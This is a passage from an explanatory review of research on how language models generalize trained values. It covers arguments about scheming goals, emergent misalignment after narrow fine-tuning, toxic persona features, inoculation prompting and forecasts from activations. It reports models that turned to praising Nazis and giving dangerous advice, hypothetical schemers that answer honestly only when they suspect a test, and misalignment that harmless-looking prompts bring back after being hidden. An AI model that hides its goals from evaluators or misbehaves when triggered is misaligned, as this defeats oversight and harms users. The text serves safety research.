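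Each additional bit in a goal's description halves the number of programs with that goal. The rule for addition has a shorter description than a list of arbitrary answers, so this count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. For goals, the prediction depends on how long the descriptions are and how many scheming goals there are. If the intended goal takes 30 bits and there are 1,024 scheming goals of 40 bits each, the two groups have equally many programs, since 1,024 × 2^(N − 40) = 2^(N − 30). If the scheming goals took 45 bits each, the intended goal would have 32 times as many programs as all the scheming goals combined.

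Nobody has measured these lengths for a real network. Carlsmith suspects that the schemer's advantage in simplicity is small, because any capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty anyway and could refer to them in its goal while adding little length. He guesses that the disadvantage of the schemer's extra reasoning outweighs this advantage.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate goal whose length one could measure. They regard goals as descriptions of behaviour, so they predict a network's goals from the behaviour in its training data. The CoinRun agent gives this view some support, since no single goal described both its actor and its critic. But their evidence that networks generalize well does not rule out scheming, because a schemer would also answer new arithmetic problems correctly. CoinRun also shows that networks can generalize successfully in ways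 that developers don't want. Still, when 2% of the coins were randomly placed in the training levels, the agents mostly learned to get the coin, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels.

### Evolution, upbringing and innate drives

People are the only known learners with human values, so both sides look to them for evidence. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Langosco and colleagues use this example to show how a learner can end up pursuing substitutes for the goal that shaped it.

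Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope both criticize counting arguments, Turner in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). They think a person's upbringing is a better comparison than evolution. Evolution set up a learning process, and each person then acquired values through experience. They think we should study how fairly simple rewards in the brain, together with a rich environment, lead most people to care about others. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who draws on neuroscience, puts more weight on innate drives. He argues that circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce social instincts, and that a learner without them could have the same upbringing and not acquire the same values.

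This again resembles the dispute between empiricists and nativists, and observing ordinary development can't settle it, because nearly every child has both human drives and human company. Hubinger calls people a weird example for a related reason. We could compare their learned values with either evolution or the brain's reward system, and we could also compare the reward system with evolution.

A language model has no childhood and no hypothalamus, but it learns from text written by people who had both. If Byrnes is right, copying the examples a child receives would not be enough, and developers would also have to supply a substitute for a child's drives. If Turner and Pope are right, developers could focus more on the order and variety of the model's experience. Either way, the fact that most children turn out well does not show that a network with different biases would.

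### Where the comparison with grammar breaks down

English speakers determine what counts as correct English, so researchers can score the questions a network forms without asking which rule it ought to have learned. People disagree about many values, however. If raters disagree about whether a kind lie is acceptable, we can still ask which rule a model learned from their ratings, but we can't settle whether that rule is correct by consulting speakers. Agreement may also affect what a learner infers. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that people treat consensus about a moral claim as evidence that the claim is universally true. The comparison with grammar therefore works best for values that nearly everyone shares, such as not lying about the dose of a medicine.

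Values are also harder to test than grammar. A network that prefers the linear rule has no reason to hide this on a minimal pair, but a schemer would have a reason to give the honest answer whenever it suspected a test. Even cases where honesty and approval lead to different answers might therefore not reveal its goal.

The CoinRun agent and many of the grammar networks began with random weights, but a language model starts fine-tuning with preferences it acquired from text. Pretraining can give a network a preference for hierarchical rules, and it could influence values in a similar way. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations partly predicted how training on one value would affect others, with a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for written descriptions of the values. The pattern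 of similarities between values was also much the same across four base models. What a model infers from examples of honesty may therefore depend more on what it already associates with honesty than on the word's dictionary meaning.

Reinforcement learning adjusts these preferences. Developers often include a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, and Belrose and Pope note that the result is a form of Bayesian inference with the pretrained model as the prior. If training fully optimizes the reward minus the penalty, the probability of an answer is

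P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) · exp(r/β),

where P₀ is its probability before the training, r is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model gives an honest answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. If both earn the same reward, these probabilities do not change. If flattery earns one point more, honesty falls to 55% when β = 0.5 and to about 6% when β = 0.2. The bias from pretraining therefore decides between equally rewarded answers, but a weak penalty lets even a small error in the rewards overwhelm it.

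This formula assumes that training considers every possible answer. In practice, reinforcement learning rewards only the actions a model takes, whereas text prediction supplies the correct next word at every position. If a model never answers a certain question honestly, its training never includes the reward an honest answer would have received. The reward also depends on the action and not the reason for it, so an honest answer gets the same reward whether the model gave it to inform or to please.

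Despite these differences, the comparison suggests that when several values lead to the same good behaviour, that behaviour cannot show which value a model has learned. Developers need cases where the values lead to different behaviour, and they need to check the ratings for those cases, since uncorrected ratings may reward the wrong value. A few such cases may be enough, as in CoinRun, or may have little effect, as with the cheese in the corner of the maze. Results from one training setup may not hold for another, and random seeds alone can change which grammatical rule a network learns, so developers should also test more than one run.

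The comparison does not justify a confident prediction about whether training will produce schemers. That would require knowing how a particular network's biases rank the goals that fit its training, and researchers have measured such rankings only for much simpler choices, such as between colour and shape or between two auxiliary verbs.

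## What do experiments show about how trained behaviour generalizes?

Researchers can test how a language model generalizes a behaviour by fine-tuning it on a narrow set of examples and then asking it questions that the examples do not cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice as examples. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

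The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report a rate of 20% on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues featured, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Betley and colleagues had picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour.

### The same code for a legitimate purpose

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned on the ordinary test questions.

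The second control shows that insecure code alone does not produce the effect, because both models trained on the same answers. The request changes what an answer implies about its writer. Suppose a helpful assistant would slip a flaw into ordinary code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. But if a teacher asks for flawed code, both kinds of assistant would supply it about equally often, so the answer leaves the odds unchanged. Betley and colleagues offered an explanation of this kind. It requires only that the network has learned from text which kinds of character do which things, not that it has intentions of its own.

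*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar contrast without any fine-tuning. Harmful text in a prompt had little effect unless the prompt presented it as the assistant's own behaviour. When eight pieces of bad financial advice appeared as the assistant's earlier answers, about 32% of the scored responses to new questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% when the advice appeared as documents. With dangerous sports advice, the rates were 34% and 1%.

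Other data fit the explanation less well. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model still "perceives" malign intent in these answers. But the explanation predicts nothing if any dataset that causes misalignment counts as implying malice, so it needs a way to measure the implied intent before training.

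### Replications and failures

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and counted it as emergently misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code behaved significantly worse. Two of the 12 models met this criterion with both random seeds, and three more met it with one seed. The two that met it with both seeds had more than 200 billion weights each, and the effect generally grew with model size.

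Smaller models do become misaligned when trained on other data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Turner and others, who trained models with 14 billion weights on bad medical, financial and sports advice. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining almost always coherent. The apparent size threshold may therefore apply only to insecure code.

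Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. At the last copy without significant misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. For one DeepSeek model, that copy came after 8 of its 40 training steps. Stopping early can therefore prevent much of the harm. The delay resembles how transformers adopted the hierarchical rule long after they had mastered their training questions. But learning the task and becoming misaligned may overlap more than these results suggest. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell, and loss can keep falling after a model's score on a task levels off.

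Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than training on the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. So part of the effect may come not from bad examples but from fine-tuning itself, which can overwrite earlier safety training.

Small details of the data matter too. Wang and colleagues reported that 120 examples of secure code were enough to make a misaligned GPT-4o behave well again. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially reported a similarly quick recovery, but found that differences in response length largely explained it. When the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

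### Why the broad rule wins

A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice just about medicine or about everything. Both rules fit the examples, though the narrow one stays closer to them. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and others showed that training reaches the broad solution much more easily, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it fits the data with a small change to the weights, and stable if it still works well after the weights are slightly disturbed.

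An invented example shows why a narrow solution can be less efficient than a broad one. Suppose that making a model's advice harmful takes a change of size 3 to its weights, and that confining the harm to medicine, like adding an exception to a rule, takes a further, perpendicular change of size 4. The broad solution then has size 3, and the narrow one has size √(3² + 4²) = 5. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and moves in small steps, so it will tend to reach the broad solution first.

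Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. They varied only the schedule, so another training method might still produce a narrower solution.

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, looked inside the model for the source of this preference. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into separate features. They proceeded in four steps:

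1. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They measured which features became more active on 44 test questions after fine-tuning on bad answers, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned ones, to see which features changed behaviour.
4. They examined the text that activated the ten most effective features.

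The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features responded to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining. Strengthening the features of a character who gives bad advice lowers the loss on the bad examples, but it also makes that character's other behaviour more likely. On this account, the preference for the broad rule is a bias left by pretraining, like the preference for hierarchical rules in models that had already been trained on a lot of text. In a further experiment that supports the idea, reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused broad misalignment. A reward conveys far less information than a written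 answer, so the model probably did not learn the harmful behaviour from scratch.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. Strengthening one of these features at a time produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

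### An evil character or a nearby prompt?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a general evil character. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. The mean rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in models that had not been fine-tuned.

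These figures overstate how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the network layer that worked best. Their comparison with evil characters gave mixed results. When a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told four models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08. But in one of them, Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so distance did not distinguish the two cases in that model.

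Their evidence against a single direction of misalignment is stronger. In Olmo, training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice shifted the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity between the shifts from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction from insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

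The form of the examples also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that misalignment spreads more easily to a new subject than to a new task. For example, models trained on harmful tutoring misbehaved more when tutoring, whatever the subject, than models trained on harmful critiques did.

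The two accounts are compatible if fine-tuning strengthens harmful characters mainly on prompts that the model represents similarly to its training examples. The model would then learn a rule broader than "write insecure code" but narrower than "be evil".

### Inoculation prompting

If a legitimate request can stop training on bad code from affecting other behaviour, developers might add such requests deliberately. Inoculation prompting adds a sentence to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out after training. Tan and colleagues first tested this by training GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in all capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, the model still answered English questions in English after training. It also learned to use capitals, though less reliably than without the sentence.

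They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to insecure code, to examples of cheating on tasks and to the unpopular tastes. Emergent misalignment fell sharply in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The effect depended on the sentence's meaning. For insecure code, a description of the flaws also reduced misalignment, but a similarly worded sentence that did not mention them did not.

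Tan and colleagues suggest that the added sentence makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. If the model gives an insecure answer a probability of 1%, the answer's surprisal is 6.6 bits. If the sentence raises the probability to 50%, the surprisal falls to 1 bit, which leaves much less loss for training to remove. In another test, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching sentence about Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

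Inoculation creates an ambiguous training set, like the questions that fit both grammatical rules. Every example contains the added sentence, so "always misbehave" and "misbehave when told to" fit the data equally well. When tested without the sentence, the models mostly follow the second rule. That rule requires little learning, since a pretrained model can already play a villain on request.

### Misbehaviour that returns

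The second rule doesn't specify what counts as being told to misbehave. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring misalignment back in models inoculated on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These instructions did not misalign the original model or one trained on secure code.

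They also returned to the control in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 models trained on it behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar teaching purpose. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%. The GPT-4.1 result weakens the explanation based on intent, because if the legitimate purpose had removed every sign of malice, the training should have left no malicious behaviour for a similar prompt to bring out.

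Adding good data can hide misalignment in the same way. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When told to format its answers as Python strings, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, and the same instruction then produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time.

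Anthropic has used inoculation in its own reinforcement learning, where models train on their own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions. Harmless and opposite instructions no longer caused misalignment, but the original inoculation sentence still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers.

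In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) asked why only some instructions bring the behaviour back. Their inoculated models, with 7 billion weights, gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation sentence. Other instructions produced rates in between, which tended to be higher when the instruction put the model in an internal state more similar to the one it had during training. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. For a model with 14 billion weights, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. This helps explain how a sentence with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger, although Kwon and colleagues did not test whether changing the internal states changes the behaviour.

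### Documents about values

Developers can also try to shape a model's preferences before they fine-tune it, as researchers did when they trained networks on brackets before English. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this with concern for animals, a value that safety training mostly ignores. They generated about 3,000 documents, such as reports by imaginary institutions. The documents described welfare as a normal part of good decisions and claimed that helpful AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings, but none contained an instruction to care about animals.

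After training on documents, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 77% on 26 questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on compassionate answers to users' questions. The document-trained model also showed more compassion towards people. But it had trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens, and the other model on only 0.19 million, so the document format may not explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, which could also have favoured the document-trained model.

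The advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples of instruction-following. Developers normally fine-tune on far more than that, so a value learned this way might not survive to release. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite a more encouraging result by Tice and others, who added documents to pretraining that described AI systems as either well or badly behaved. Their models behaved accordingly, and the difference persisted through later training. Tice and others also found that such documents are somewhat less effective when added near the end of pretraining, so timing may partly explain why the two results differ. The studies also differed in the amount of text and the choice of value.

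### Predicting how one value affects others

Good values can also have unwanted side effects. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to flatter users. To predict such side effects, Liu's team first measured them for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave.

They trained four base models separately on each of 49 of these values, using two methods. One was supervised fine-tuning on answers that followed the value, and the other was training on pairs of answers to prefer the one that followed it better. They then tested every trained model on all 66 values, with 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. If a model follows value B in a share a of the relevant scenarios before training on value A, and in a share a′ afterwards, the effect of A on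 B is

G(A, B) = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a)/a otherwise.

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap to 100%. A fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5. Each combination of model and method produced a table of 49 × 66 such effects.

The task was to predict these tables from the similarity between values, measured before the model was trained on them. The simplest method compared written descriptions of the values. Another method, called persona vectors, had the base model generate responses that supported a value and responses that opposed it. The value's vector was the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets. If two values had similar vectors, training on one should strengthen the other.

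The best methods based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for descriptions. Comparing only the text of example responses gave a correlation between these two.

Suppose we predict which of two effects is larger. If the data are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.45 means we would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 52% using written descriptions and 50% by guessing. Even a perfect similarity score could not reach 100%, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits the correlation to 0.89, or about 86% correct. Most of the predictable pattern is therefore still unexplained.

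Liu and colleagues also trained a model on each of 64 random sets of six values, then inserted a message that went against those values into the conversation. Models whose six values had more similar vectors were more likely to return to their values afterwards (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions did not significantly predict this.

### How well can we forecast generalization?

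The table compares the main forecasts. All the figures are rank correlations, and the first is negative because harmfulness falls with distance.

| Study | What it predicts | Using activations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Which groups of prompts draw harmful answers after fine-tuning | −0.73 | −0.07 without fine-tuning |
| Kwon and colleagues | Which instructions bring back misalignment after inoculation | 0.77 to 0.89 | 0.51 to 0.67, using text |
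| Liu and colleagues | How training on one value affects another | 0.45 | 0.05, using descriptions |

The first two studies predict where a known problem will appear, which is easier than predicting what training on a new dataset will do. Kwon and colleagues also measured models that had already been fine-tuned, so developers can use their method to guide testing but not to foresee problems before training. Liu and colleagues attempted the harder prediction, and their correlation is the weakest of the three.

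Forecasts can also fail when a prompt changes slightly. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of eight questions by adding one or a few random tokens to the end. Harmfulness varied between versions of the same question by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model, and distance from the training data hardly predicted this variation. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own answers predicted it better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but finding that direction requires training the model first.

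Developers can make a useful guess about which prompts to check after training on a known kind of bad data, but they cannot reliably predict from a new dataset which values a model will learn. Warning signs during training may help. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, before their tests detected any misalignment.

Some methods from the grammar experiments have carried over better than others. Inoculation uses ambiguous examples, but the ambiguity is between misbehaving always and misbehaving only on request, not between two values such as honesty and approval. Liu and colleagues put values in conflict only in their tests, so their results do not show which value a model learns from examples that fit both equally.

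Removing evidence is harder. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version when both were fine-tuned on bad advice, so damage to refusal training cannot be the whole explanation. Vetter and colleagues linked misalignment to stories about villains, but they did not pretrain the models again without those stories. That test would be the equivalent of filtering questions out of a child-scale corpus, and it would show whether the stories cause the preference or only resemble it.

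Studies of values also use far fewer random seeds than studies of grammar. Grammar researchers have trained 50 to 100 networks in a single condition, while Schreiber and Goldstein used two seeds per model and Dubiński and colleagues used three to ten in most of their experiments. In one of those experiments, the same instruction brought back an unwanted persona in up to 90% of answers from some runs and in none from others. With two seeds, a model that becomes misaligned in half of its runs would look consistently misaligned a quarter of the time and safe another quarter.
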